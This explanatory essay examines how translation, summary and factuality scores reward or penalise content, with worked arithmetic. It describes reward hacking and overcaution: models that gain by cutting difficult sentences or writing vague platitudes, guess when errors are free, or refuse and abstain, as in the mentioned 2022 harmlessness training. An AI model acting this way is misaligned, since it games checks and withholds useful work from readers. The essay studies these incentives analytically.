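The Chinese translator who turned griffins into monsters lost points for it in Zhang and colleagues' study. The same decision could equally earn credit, since it gave Chinese readers something they would recognise. *Creativity in translation* (Guerberof-Arenas and Toral, 2022) uses a creativity index that adds points when a translator departs from the original at a difficult spot and subtracts points for errors.

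### Shifts and reproductions

Annotators first mark the "units of creative potential" in the source text, the places where a translator can't rely on routine and has to solve a problem. Typical units are metaphors, puns, idioms, slang, rhymes and cultural references.

Reviewers then look at how a translation handles each unit. A rendering that keeps the original idea or image is a reproduction, even if it reads well. One that departs from it, for example by being vaguer or more specific or by swapping one metaphor for another, is a creative shift. Reviewers give no credit for omissions or for renderings with too many errors to classify.

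*Creativity Bias* (Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas, 2026) gives the example of a character who "had emerged" from her book. The Catalan translation "havia emergit" is a reproduction because it keeps the same verb. Another translation, "havia aixecat el cap" ("had lifted her head"), is a creative shift.

The terms come from the translation scholar Gerrit Bayer-Hohenwarter, who built on Paul Kussmaul's work from the 1990s and developed a way of scoring creativity in translations by students and professionals. As Guerberof-Arenas and Toral summarise it, she looked at four things: whether a translation meets the brief, whether the translator uses shifts or reproductions, how unusual a solution is compared with other people's, and how many solutions one translator can think of for the same problem. The index uses only the first two, so a shift earns credit even if every other translator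 would have made the same one.

To check whether a translation is acceptable, reviewers mark errors under a version of MQM. A minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 15, and each kudos takes 1 point off the total. The formula is:

index = (creative shifts ÷ units − (error points − kudos) ÷ words in the source text) × 100

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral include errors because a score for departures alone would reward a machine translation that made something up.

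### What a shift is worth

In a 150-word passage with 20 units, each creative shift adds 100 ÷ 20 = 5 points to the index, and each error point subtracts 100 ÷ 150, or about 0.67. The table shows three invented translations, none with kudos.

| Translation | Creative shifts | Error points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, no errors | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Freer, six minor errors | 8 | 6 | 36 |
| Freer, two critical errors | 8 | 30 | 20 |

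The literal translation has no errors, so it would get full marks under a score that only deducts points. Under this creativity score it gets 0, while an error-free translation that departs from the original at all 20 units gets 100, the maximum without kudos.

The third row is harder to accept, because a translation with two critical errors easily beats one with none. This happens because one shift offsets 7.5 error points. A bold rendering that counts as a shift but contains a major error still raises the score, since it gains 5 points and loses 3.3. The ATA exam discourages such risks, but under the index a bold rendering only has to avoid a critical error and remain good enough to classify.

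Kudos, on the other hand, add very little to the score. If a translator finds a superb rendering that keeps the original image, the kudos adds 0.67 points, whereas a dull paraphrase of the same unit would add 5.

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral give no reason for this exchange rate, and neither do Gerrits and colleagues, who use the same formula. The rate follows from dividing shifts by units and errors by words. If annotators marked 40 units in the passage instead of 20, a shift would offset only 3.75 error points. This is odd, because a good solution then counts for less against an error in the texts that demand the most invention.

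The rate also depends on how annotators settle their disagreements. In the 2022 study, two annotators marked units in a 2,548-word story. They agreed on 77, and only one of them marked another 108. The researchers kept all 185, so a shift offset about 14 error points. If they had kept only the 77, a shift would have offset 33.

### When a departure is a mistake

A change counts as a shift whether or not it improves the text, so a vaguer rendering counts as much as a new joke. In the 2022 study, 28 of the 79 shifts in the human Dutch translation were vaguer renderings, compared with 6 of 82 in the human Catalan one.

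A sentence can gain credit for creativity even when it mistranslates the original. In one Catalan translation, "What man in my shoes wouldn't be happy?" became a sentence meaning "Who would be happy in my place?" All three reviewers classified "in my place" as a creative shift because it dropped the image of the shoes. But the translation also dropped the negation, which reversed the meaning. One reviewer marked this sentence with a major error, and the other two marked only minor ones. Because one creative shift offset 14 error points, the sentence raised the score under each reviewer's marking.

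Students' translations give broader evidence. Guerberof-Arenas, Valdez and Dorst (2024), in *Does training in post-editing affect creativity?*, had eleven master's students translate three very short pieces by Hemingway into Dutch, partly from scratch and partly by correcting output from DeepL. A professional literary translator who reviewed the results found errors in 230 of the 275 creative shifts (84%), but in only 108 of the 720 reproductions (15%). Some students merged or split Hemingway's sentences to make them flow better, and she counted many of these changes as errors because sentence length and structure are part of his style.

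These pieces had 50 units in 468 words, so a shift would offset about 9 error points. A student who made a shift containing a major error would still have scored higher than one who reproduced the original correctly.

Guerberof-Arenas and colleagues note that professionals' shifts had not led to more errors in the earlier research. Counting shifts may therefore be a fair way to measure professionals, who mostly depart from a text for good reasons. It is much less safe as a target, because a translator who wants a higher score can paraphrase every idiom, whether or not it needs it, and the formula penalizes only the errors that result.

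### The Vonnegut study

Guerberof-Arenas and Toral used the index to find out whether machine translation limits translators' creativity. For both Catalan and Dutch, they compared three versions of Kurt Vonnegut's story *2BR02B*: a human translation, the output of a machine translation system trained on novels, and a post-edited version, in which translators corrected that output.

For each language, two professional literary translators each translated half of the story from scratch and post-edited the other half, so the human and post-edited versions came from the same people. Five other literary translators, three for Catalan and two for Dutch, reviewed all the versions in their language without knowing how each was produced. The table gives their average marks.

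| Version | Creative shifts (of 185 units) | Error points | Kudos | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan, human | 82 | 31 | 5 | 43 |
| Catalan, post-edited | 65 | 66 | 3 | 33 |
| Catalan, machine | 15 | 416 | 0 | −8 |
| Dutch, human | 79 | 75 | 31 | 41 |
| Dutch, post-edited | 63 | 221 | 8 | 25 |
| Dutch, machine | 26 | 528 | 1 | −7 |

All five reviewers called the human translation extremely good, yet it scored only 43 in Catalan and 41 in Dutch. Even without a machine's suggestion, the translators reproduced the original idea in more than half of the units. A good translator therefore wouldn't aim for a score of 100, and the index can't serve as a percentage of possible quality.

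The reviewers also agreed that the machine translation was extremely bad, and they placed the post-edited version between it and the human translation. The index and the error points alone both give the same order, so the credit for shifts changed the distances between the versions here but not their ranking. In Catalan, shifts account for about 9 points of the gap between the human and post-edited versions, and errors and kudos account for about 1.5. In Dutch, the difference in error points was much larger, and shifts account for only a little over half of the gap.

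The 31 kudos for the Dutch human translation added only 1.2 points to its index. The small effect may be a good thing, because the Catalan reviewers gave the Catalan human translation an average of 5 kudos, and it is unclear whether the Dutch translators were better or the Dutch reviewers were more generous.

Despite Pedersen's worry about subjectivity, reviewers in the Vonnegut study agreed more about shifts than about errors in five of the six versions. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.53 for shifts and from 0.14 to 0.50 for errors, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. But the shifts were easier to judge, because the units were already marked and reviewers only had to decide whether the translator had changed the idea, not whether the change was good.

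### Poems, stories and thrillers

Gerrits and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger machine translator and more kinds of writing. They used three English passages (a poem by Amy Lowell, part of a literary short story and part of a thriller) and three Russian ones (a poem and two extracts, one from Sergei Lukyanenko's *Night Watch*). The passages are 97 to 182 words long.

Two experienced literary translators worked into Dutch from both languages, and two others worked from English into Catalan. Each passage again had a human, a machine and a post-edited version, for 27 translations in total. The machine translations came from GPT-4o, with a prompt that asked for a creative translation and described the author and the context. This combination worked best among the several systems and prompts the researchers had tried.

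Doctoral students who were also translators marked the units and classified the shifts, while the four professional translators marked errors and kudos. The table gives the average index for each type of translation.

| Languages | Human | Post-edited | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Dutch | 62.2 | 28.9 | −15.9 |
| English to Catalan | 30.0 | 15.2 | −31.6 |
| Russian to Dutch | 60.1 | 32.2 | −50.8 |

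The order is the same as in the Vonnegut study for all three language pairs, but the levels are harder to interpret. The human translators made 43 shifts in the three English passages when translating into Dutch and 22 when translating into Catalan. The Catalan translators may have been more cautious, or the people classifying their shifts may have been stricter.

Each average also covers only three passages, so one bad translation can dominate it. GPT-4o's translation of the Russian poem by Bella Akhmadulina had 176 error points for 97 words and an index of −149.8. Without the poem, GPT-4o's average would be about −1 instead of −50.8. The index caps credit for shifts at 100 but doesn't limit deductions for errors.

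In two of the nine passages, the version with more error points has the higher index. The human Dutch translation of Sylvia Townsend Warner's short story had 8 error points, and the post-edited one had 5. But the human translator made 19 shifts and the post-editor made 10, so the index is 80.0 for the human version and 42.4 for the post-edited one. The human version of the Akhmadulina poem also had more error points, 29 to 23, but a slightly higher index, 44.7 to 40.8.

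These are the cases where someone would want a score that gives credit. It is unclear whether the index scored them correctly, because Gerrits and colleagues report no overall ratings of the finished translations. To find out whether the extra shifts made Warner's story better, readers would have to compare the two versions without seeing any marks.

The professionals who marked errors had also produced the translations. They never marked their own work, but they all marked passages they had already translated or post-edited. In eight of nine cases, the person who judged GPT-4o's version had written the human translation of the same passage. It must be hard to judge a machine's version fairly after translating the passage oneself. This could have widened the gap between human and machine, but the gap is too large for this to explain all of it.

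### An automatic judge that marks good solutions as errors

Marking units, shifts and errors by hand is slow, so Gerrits and colleagues tested whether software could replace the annotators. None of the nine standard translation metrics correlated above 0.2 with the professionals' count of shifts, and four correlated negatively. Even for errors, the highest correlation was only 0.39. Despite its questions about literary quality, LiTransProQA gave GPT-4o a higher average score than the human translators for two of the three language pairs.

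They then had GPT-5.2 mark errors as a human annotator would, with instructions to mark objective errors and ignore preferences. It went through each translation one sentence at a time, because in trials on whole passages the models had found only one to six errors in machine translations, while professionals found 18 on average.

The professionals awarded 38 kudos across the 27 translations. GPT-5.2 marked 15 of the passages they had praised as errors, seven of them major. One translated "inwardly assenting" into Dutch as, roughly, "tacitly had to agree", which turned a stiff English phrase into natural Dutch. Another replaced "pours" with a verb meaning "splashes".

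It treated cultural adaptation similarly. An American second floor is a European first floor, and the human translator into Dutch adjusted it correctly. GPT-5.2 marked the adjustment as an error but missed the same wording in the post-edited version. GPT-4o had kept "second floor", which is wrong in Dutch, and got no mark for it. GPT-5.2 also objected when translators converted feet into metres. (Some of those objections may have had a basis. Fifteen feet is about 4.6 metres, and the Dutch versions had five.)

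GPT-5.2 often penalised phrases that had earned kudos, but it marked about 12 errors per passage, so some would have fallen on those phrases by chance. Gerrits and colleagues don't report how often it marked ordinary phrases of similar length, so we can't tell whether it penalised good solutions more than anything else.

The error totals are stronger evidence of a bias. Professionals marked about 50 errors in the human translations and nearly 160 in GPT-4o's, while GPT-5.2 marked a little over 100 in each. A publisher relying on GPT-5.2's counts would have seen no difference between an experienced literary translator and a machine. This pattern could come from a preference for literal wording or for text from a related model, since OpenAI developed both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

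Only 28.3% of the errors that GPT-5.2 marked overlapped with errors that a professional had marked. GPT-5.2 classed more than three quarters of the errors it marked as accuracy errors, whereas the professionals divided theirs almost equally between accuracy and style, with fewer in grammar and spelling. Some of the other 71.7% may still have been real errors. Human reviewers in the Vonnegut study often disagreed about errors too, and in the 2026 study no second professional marked the same translations, so we don't know how much two experts would have overlapped.

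GPT-5.2 did no better with creative shifts. When asked to find the units itself, it marked almost every sentence, so the researchers gave it the human list of units for each translation, 564 in all. It agreed with the human classification in 63.6% of cases. Answering "reproduction" every time would have given 62.4% agreement, because 352 of the 564 units were reproductions.

The people classifying shifts found 103 in the human translations and 35 in the machine ones, while GPT-5.2 found 55 in the human translations and 54 in the machine ones. An index built from GPT-5.2's marks correlated with the professionals' index at 0.16, which is indistinguishable from zero with 27 translations. The professionals gave the human translation of Warner's story 80.0, and GPT-5.2 gave it 16.8.

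### Explaining the good solution to the judge

A judge may do better if someone first explains what a good translation of a passage has to achieve. Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026), in *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, tried this with 71 lines from five Soviet comedies that Russian speakers still quote as jokes. They took the lines from online polls where hundreds of viewers had named their favourites, which avoids disagreement among annotators about which passages are difficult.

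For each line, a language model drafted a possible translation and an explanation of why the line is funny or hard to translate. A human expert corrected and approved both. The researchers then gave this material to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and had it mark errors in new translations of the line, telling it to accept any translation that had the same effect. They compared Claude's ranking of six ways of prompting a translation model with a human evaluator's.

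The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 for translations by GPT-6 Sol and 0.73 for those by Claude Opus 5.5. When Sonnet 5.5 judged whole films without the explanations, the correlations were −0.21 and −0.32. The prompt for whole films also included an instruction not to penalise creative departures, which was evidently not enough. Length was part of the problem, because a few famous lines hardly affect the score of a whole film. But standard metrics also failed when they scored only the famous lines, and tended to give the more literal versions higher scores.

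Zamaraeva and colleagues' score adds no points for strengths. It counts errors, as MQM does, but losing the joke counts as an error. One character uses deliberately uneducated Russian to refuse to do something, and the approved English translation is "I ain't doing no such thing!" Both the human and Sonnet 5.5 marked every version in standard English as a major style error. Once someone has written down what makes a line good, a deduction-only score can penalise a translation that lacks it.

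However, the judge can follow the explanation too closely. For one film, excluding translations copied from the approved ones, it gave its best score to versions that GPT-5.2 had produced with the explanations in its prompt. The human evaluator considered these the worst, partly because GPT-5.2 had sometimes turned a sarcastic remark into a plain insult. The high correlations are also partly due to a condition in which the translator received the approved translations, which any judge with the same list would recognise. Without that condition, the correlations fall to 0.67 and 0.52. The human whose ranking set the standard for the English translations had also approved the explanations, so a second evaluator might have agreed with the judge less.

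## Error lists for machine-written articles and book summaries

Zamaraeva and colleagues could penalise a lost joke because someone had written down what made the line funny. Nobody can write such a note for a news article that a model makes up, since there is no original to compare it with. Researchers have still drawn up error lists for such articles and for summaries of whole books. The two best-known lists date from 2021 and 2023. Their results about particular models are out of date, but their treatment of detail is still relevant.

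### Ten kinds of fault in a news paragraph

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, present Scarecrow, a scheme for marking faults in short passages. They gave language models the first sentence of a news article and had them write the next paragraph, and they included the journalist's own paragraph for comparison. Ten trained crowd workers read each paragraph without knowing its source. For each problem, they highlighted the smallest stretch of text that contained it, chose its type and one of three severity levels, and explained what was wrong. This produced about 41,000 marks on 1,300 paragraphs.

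Five of the ten types concern language: faulty grammar or usage, straying from the opening sentence, repetition, self-contradiction, and incoherence, which covers any other confusing passage. Three concern facts: bad arithmetic, breaches of common sense, and statements the reader knows to be false, such as "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau". The last two, called "reader issues", are Technical Jargon, for words only a specialist would understand, and Needs Google, for claims a reader would have to look up.

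Dou and colleagues compared the journalists with GPT-3, two sizes of GPT-2 and a model trained on news. The journalists' paragraphs had the fewest marks for incoherence, known falsehoods and breaches of common sense, but the most for jargon and for claims that need a web search. Those last two categories together made up nearly half of all marks on GPT-3's paragraphs under the standard settings.

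### What it costs to be specific

One training example describes an "800-megawatt photovoltaic plant" in Chile, built at "a record low cost of $129 per megawatt-hour". According to the training material, the example contains at least two claims to look up, and "photovoltaic" is jargon. If the writer had put "A big solar plant opened in Chile, and it was cheap", a worker would have had little to mark, but the reader would have learned much less.

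Dou and colleagues told the workers not to look anything up, so a figure that a reporter has confirmed gets the same mark as one that a model invented.

Dou and colleagues call reader issues "not errors, per se" and leave them out when they compare error totals. Counting all the marks gives the strange result that seven of the 14 GPT-3 settings had fewer problems per paragraph than human writing, in which a worker marked 2.9 on average. Dou and colleagues' own comparison also leaves out the mildest grammar errors and measures the share of the text that workers marked. By that measure, GPT-3's best setting only matched the journalists.

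Even that tie is doubtful. One of the researchers rechecked 160 marks and estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's best text were real errors, compared with 9% of those on the human text. People who are looking for errors will mark something even in good writing, so an excellent text may never get the top score.

Specific details may attract more than their share of these false marks. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators checked short highlights against a longer description, and one error type was "non-checkable", for information missing from the description. Experts who reviewed a sample of the marks found no actual error in slightly over half. The researchers suspect that annotators who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as an error. (Only 24% of the annotators passed an attention check, so carelessness must explain some of it.)

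Detailed text can be unsupported, though, and a reader who accepts every precise figure will miss such errors. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) classifies the failures of AI systems that search the web and write long reports. Over 39% of the failures occurred when the systems wrote the content, particularly when they produced unsupported material that looked professional.

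Dou and colleagues suggest that the Needs Google marks would be better used as a list of claims to check against evidence. A scorer could then deduct points only for the false claims, though true details would still earn nothing. They also suggest a "Generic" label for dialogue that is correct but offers nothing new, and some typologies for creative writing list vagueness as an error.

### Summarising a book in pieces

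*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) studied summaries of 100 newly published books. The books averaged 190,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4 could then take in only about 8,000 at a time, so the researchers split each book into pieces and tried two ways of turning them into one summary. In hierarchical merging, the model summarises each piece separately, then merges neighbouring summaries until only one is left. In incremental updating, it goes through the pieces in order and revises a running summary after each one, compressing it when it gets too long.

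Four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries without the books. They highlighted anything confusing and wrote down the questions it raised. Chang and colleagues sorted the marks into eight types of coherence error. The table gives the number of errors per 100 sentences.

| Error type | What is wrong | Incremental | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity omission | A person, place or object lacks explanation | 7.30 | 3.71 |
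| Event omission | An event lacks key details | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Causal omission | A reason or motive is missing | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Discontinuity | The time or perspective jumps | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Duplication | The same information appears twice | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Salience | A detail doesn't contribute to the main plot | 1.42 | 1.03 |
| Inconsistency | Parts of the story contradict each other | 0.97 | 1.03 |
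| Language | Spelling, grammar or wording is faulty | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The three kinds of omission account for more than half of the errors under both methods. Under MQM, an omission is something that the translator left out. With book summaries, a reader who doesn't have the book can only notice missing details about something the summary mentions. For example, the reader can notice that a summary doesn't explain who "a mysterious man" visiting the hero is, but not that it leaves the man out altogether.

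### Why cutting a difficult sentence raises the score

BooookScore is the percentage of a summary's sentences that contain none of the eight errors. GPT-4 marks the errors, one sentence at a time. Human checkers accepted 78.2% of its marks and 79.7% of those made by other humans. A sentence with any error counts as faulty, however minor the error. Chang and colleagues did not weight errors by severity because they considered the relative importance of such errors ill-defined.

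Suppose a ten-sentence summary of an invented novel has two sentences that raise questions. One is "Marta burns the letters because they prove that her uncle sold the harbour." The summary hasn't mentioned any letters. The table shows how different changes to the summary would affect its score, assuming that none of the new sentences raise questions.

| Change | Clean sentences | All sentences | Score |
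|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Add ten vague sentences | 18 | 20 | 90 |
| Cut both difficult sentences | 8 | 8 | 100 |
| Replace both with vague ones ("Marta confronts her family's past") | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Keep both and add a sentence explaining each | 12 | 12 | 100 |

The last change is the one a good editor would make, but it takes up space and the explanations may raise new questions. Cutting is easier and scores just as well. An extra sentence raises the expected score only if its chance of being clean is higher than the summary's current share of clean sentences. That chance must be above 80% when the score is 80, and above 95% when it is 95. The higher a writer's score, the less reason they have to attempt anything difficult.

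Chang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often wrote vague sentences, such as "The story highlights the resilience and determination of the characters", which fit none of the eight error types unless they repeat something. They also found that Claude 2 left out important material when it read the books in very large pieces. Its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of an Indian family in Uganda, skipped the first generation. Across all the books, Claude 2's summaries in this setup averaged 90.3 with merging and 90.9 with updating. GPT-4's best score under comparable settings was slightly lower, at 89.1, although its summaries were longer and more detailed.

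There is no sign that the models were exploiting the score. Chang and colleagues found no relationship between length and score among 100 of GPT-4's summaries. But nobody had trained these models to raise the score, so this may not hold for models trained on such scores.

### More coherence or more detail?

GPT-4's summaries scored 90.8 with hierarchical merging and 82.4 with incremental updating. With smaller pieces and a shorter length limit, the scores were 89.1 and 82.5. The four proofreaders then compared 100 pairs of GPT-4 summaries, each pair containing one summary from each method.

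| Question | Preferred incremental | Preferred hierarchical | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 83 | 11 | 6 |
| Structure | 35 | 59 | 6 |
| Logic | 38 | 53 | 9 |
| Overall | 44 | 54 | 2 |

A gap of about eight points in coherence thus came with only a slight overall preference, which could be due to chance. Some annotators knowingly accepted less coherence for more detail. Whether that was a good choice depends partly on whether the details were accurate, and Chang and colleagues found factual errors under every setup.

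Newer models can process a whole book at once. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) gave whole books to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can take in a million tokens. Methods for merging summaries of a book's parts have also improved. In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), adding passages from the book at the merging stage produced the highest share of correct claims, 10% above the baseline methods.

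### When a partial measure misleads

Chang and colleagues could fairly reply that BooookScore was meant to measure only coherence. They say they did not evaluate factual accuracy directly, and they asked about detail separately. As *FABLES* (2024) points out, a reader can judge a summary's coherence from the summary alone but needs the book to check its accuracy and choice of content.

A measure that covers only some qualities of a text does no harm if someone also measures the others, or if the texts hardly differ in them. It becomes misleading when people use it to choose the best text and the texts that score higher are worse in some quality it leaves out.

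Comparing current models with human writers on coherence alone can give the wrong ranking. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, had crowd workers compare human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models. On scales from 1 to 5, GPT and Claude beat the human writers on coherence by 0.13 to 0.25 points. But the human writers led all five models on informativeness and accuracy by 0.17 to 0.51 points, and the workers ranked the human summary higher overall in 66 to 90% of comparisons.

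Earlier studies found that people preferred the models' summaries. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because people confuse fluency with content when they judge a summary as a whole. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own workers' overall rankings favoured the human writers. Perhaps rating each quality separately made the workers pay more attention to content.

Adding an accuracy check may not help, because vague sentences can pass that too. The annotation rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as faithful even if it omits specific details or uses broader terms. This definition of accuracy is reasonable, but a vague sentence like "Marta confronts her family's past" satisfies it and is also coherent.

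Accuracy checks can penalise useful information. Liu and colleagues found that human writers often add background to help the reader. When a checker accepted only claims found in the source, human summaries of scientific papers scored below the average of the five models. Their scores recovered once the checker could use outside sources.

### Measuring what a summary leaves out

Completeness therefore needs its own measure, and the existing ones are unreliable. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) built up summaries one sentence at a time and tested whether scores rose with completeness. Scores based on shared wording with a reference summary tended to fall. The share of claims that the source supported tended to rise when Llama-3.3-70B checked them and to fall when a smaller model did. Llama's ratings of informativeness and other qualities tended to rise, but no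 more than 13% of the added sentences raised them.

Cachola and colleagues also tried giving credit for content. They asked a model to list what a particular reader needed to know, then counted how much of it the summary covered. Twenty people then compared summaries written in answer to their own questions. The content score agreed with their choices no better than chance, and none of the other scores beat chance by a meaningful amount. A stronger judge model than the two tested might do better.

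Tests for long research reports now usually score more than the absence of errors. *DREAM* (2026) describes several benchmarks that rate insight or depth of analysis as well as source quality. *DEER* (2025) has 25 criteria, drawn partly from 80 professional standards, and *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) rates qualities such as comprehensiveness from 0 to 4.

A judge then has to recognise depth, which is harder than spotting a missing explanation. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) examines cases in which automatic judges preferred the worse of two reports. Some judges had mistaken tidy organisation for depth. In one case, the judge dismissed a real record as fabricated because it lacked information about it, but did not flag the same number in the other report.

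## Why penalties alone favour silence, and what safety training showed

In the summary about Marta, cutting the two difficult sentences raised the score as much as explaining them did. A model trained on a score like that would gain by cutting difficult sentences from every answer, and simple arithmetic shows how strong that incentive is. The closest thing to a real test came in 2022, when Anthropic trained chatbots to be harmless and found that they often refused to answer.

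### What one more claim is worth

Suppose a model could add a claim to its answer, and the claim has a probability q of being wrong. A wrong claim costs a penalty of w points, and a correct one earns a credit of b points. On average, adding the claim changes the score by:

expected change = b × (1 − q) − w × q

A deduction-only score gives no credit, so b is 0 and the expected change is −w × q. This is negative for any claim that might be wrong, however useful. An empty text loses nothing, so no text has a better expected score.

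A claim that is certain to be right incurs no penalty, so a text containing only such claims scores the same as an empty text. Few claims are that safe, though, because q is really the chance that the scorer marks the claim as wrong, and scorers also mark correct claims as wrong, as Dou and colleagues' workers did in the journalists' paragraphs.

With a credit of 1 and a penalty of 3, the expected change is (1 − q) − 3q, or 1 − 4q. This is positive when q is below 0.25, so a claim is worth making if it is more than 75% likely to be right. In general, for a credit b and a penalty w, the chance of being right has to exceed w ÷ (b + w). This threshold depends only on the ratio of penalty to credit.

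The table applies this to an invented essay about the declining harbour town. The last three columns show the essay's expected score after each claim, assuming the model adds the claims in order from safest to riskiest.

| Claim added | Chance of being right | Penalty of 3, no credit | Penalty of 3, credit of 1 | Share of correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | – |
| The town had a working harbour | 99% | −0.03 | 0.96 | 99% |
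| Its herring trade declined | 95% | −0.18 | 1.76 | 97% |
| The railway took away freight | 85% | −0.63 | 2.16 | 93% |
| The last cannery closed in 1968 | 70% | −1.53 | 1.96 | 87% |
| A bank failure ruined the fleet owners | 50% | −3.03 | 0.96 | 80% |

If a score only penalises errors, the best essay is blank, because a blank essay contains no errors. When correct claims also earn credit, the best essay has three claims. If the score is instead the share of claims that are correct, the best essay makes one safe claim, such as that a harbour town had a harbour.

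As with BooookScore, an addition raises the average only if it is safer than what is already there. Once the safest claim is in place, any riskier claim lowers the score, but ten more claims as safe as the first would keep the share at 99%. An average can therefore favour a long text full of platitudes as much as a short one. MQM's penalty per sentence has the same weakness. A five-sentence text with one major error gets 1 penalty point per sentence, and adding five harmless sentences cuts that to 0.5.

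The share of correct claims is undefined for an empty text, because there are no claims to divide by. Someone has to choose a score for it, and if they choose 100%, writing nothing again earns the highest possible score.

Giving credit for correct claims still rewards the wrong things if every correct claim earns the same. The model scores better by mentioning the harbour and leaving out the cannery, though the reader may have wanted to know about the cannery. If the cannery claim earned 3 points, it would be worth making at 70% confidence.

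### The same threshold in quizzes

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this arithmetic to explain the opposite problem, guessing. Of the ten popular language model tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A correct answer typically earns a point, and a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. The penalty w is then 0, so a guess raises the expected score if it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still invent facts after training that should have stopped it.

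The 2025 paper proposes telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t ÷ (1 − t) points, which is the formula above with b set to 1. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 and 90% gives 9. (The paper prints 2 as the penalty for 75%, evidently by mistake.) The principle is much older than language models, and the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have penalised wrong answers.

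A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Its score can be compared with those of two small OpenAI models that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested in a later version of the study, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They gave the models 4,326 factual questions from a test called SimpleQA. The table shows the two models' results per 100 questions and the scores they would get under three rules.

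| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 20.8 | 76.8 | 0 |
| Score with credit of 1, no penalty | 16.0 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Score with credit of 1, penalty of 1 | −4.8 | −56.2 | 0 |
| Score with no credit, penalty of 1 | −20.8 | −76.8 | 0 |

o4-mini comes first when errors are free, though it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. Once an error costs as much as a correct answer earns, saying nothing beats both models. GPT-5-mini scores above zero only if an error costs less than about 0.77 points. Credit for correct answers is therefore no guarantee against silence if the model is wrong often enough.

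Neither model was told how errors would count. Kalai and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2026 with the scoring rule in the prompt. All four scored above zero with a penalty of 1 but below zero with penalties of 3 and 9, where never answering would have scored higher. They were overconfident and answered questions when their chance of being right was below the stated threshold.

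Training on such a score could reduce this overconfidence in two ways. The model could learn which of its answers are likely to be wrong and withhold only those, or it could answer fewer questions overall. The first is at least possible. When GPT-5 was told that an error would lose it 1 point, its average score per question rose from 0.05 to 0.18. It rose to 0.30 when the researchers had GPT-5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed.

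### Leaving things out of a longer text

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, points out that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. This is a good solution in a quiz, because a user who reads "I don't know" knows to look elsewhere.

In an essay, abstaining usually means leaving out a claim, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing. The 2025 paper lists omitting details among the ways to signal uncertainty, along with hedging and asking questions. But an omission signals uncertainty only to a reader who expected the detail. Someone who reads that the harbour declined because of the herring trade and the railway has no reason to suspect that the model left out an uncertain claim about a bank.

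A model can also make a claim safer by making it vaguer. "The last cannery closed in 1968" might be 70% likely to be right, and "The last cannery closed in the 1960s" 90%. If a correct claim earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the expected change in score rises from −0.2 to 0.6. The reader benefits too, because the vaguer claim is more reliable. But "The last cannery eventually closed" would earn close to 1 point and is nearly useless. A score that gives all correct claims equal credit therefore rewards empty claims as well as sensibly cautious ones.

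Kalai and colleagues mostly discuss single questions. They suggest that their framework could cover longer texts, such as biographies, by counting the whole text as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they think it would be more natural to consider the number of falsehoods. The all-or-nothing rule would heavily penalise long texts. If each claim is 95% likely to be right and errors are independent, a text with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of containing no error. With a threshold of 75%, the model could make at most five claims, and it would do best to make only one, since a correct one-claim biography earns the same point.

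### What stands in the way of silence

Few developers would train a model only on penalties for false claims. Several ordinary features of training and scoring discourage empty texts, some more effectively than others.

A scorer can penalise missing content, as translation schemes do. If the penalty is 1 for leaving out a required point and 3 for getting it wrong, the model should include any point it is more than two thirds likely to get right. Penalising omissions therefore has much the same effect as giving credit. It also needs a list of required points, which the harbour essay lacks.

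A minimum length stops the model from submitting a blank page, but the model can still fill the space with the sentences least likely to be penalised. Of the remedies here, this one seems the most likely to produce vague prose.

Developers also often subtract a penalty for drift from the starting model, measured by how far the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. Suppose the starting model leaves one answer in a million empty. A model that always did so would have a drift of 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. If the penalty is 0.1 points per unit of drift, that model loses about 1.4 points, so it still scores better if the usual answers lose more than that. Training might never produce such a model, however, because it can only reinforce answers that the model actually writes. The starting model already writes plenty of somewhat shorter and vaguer answers, so these turn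 up early in training, and favouring them adds little drift.

The last obstacle is that a reward usually has other parts. A model that also earns points for being helpful loses those points when it says nothing. Whether this is enough to discourage silence depends on how large the other parts are and whether they apply to the same questions.

The derivation therefore shows that penalties alone push the model towards silence, but not where training will end up. The pressure could be too weak to notice, or it could make answers blander long before the model gives an empty one.

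### How harmless assistants became evasive

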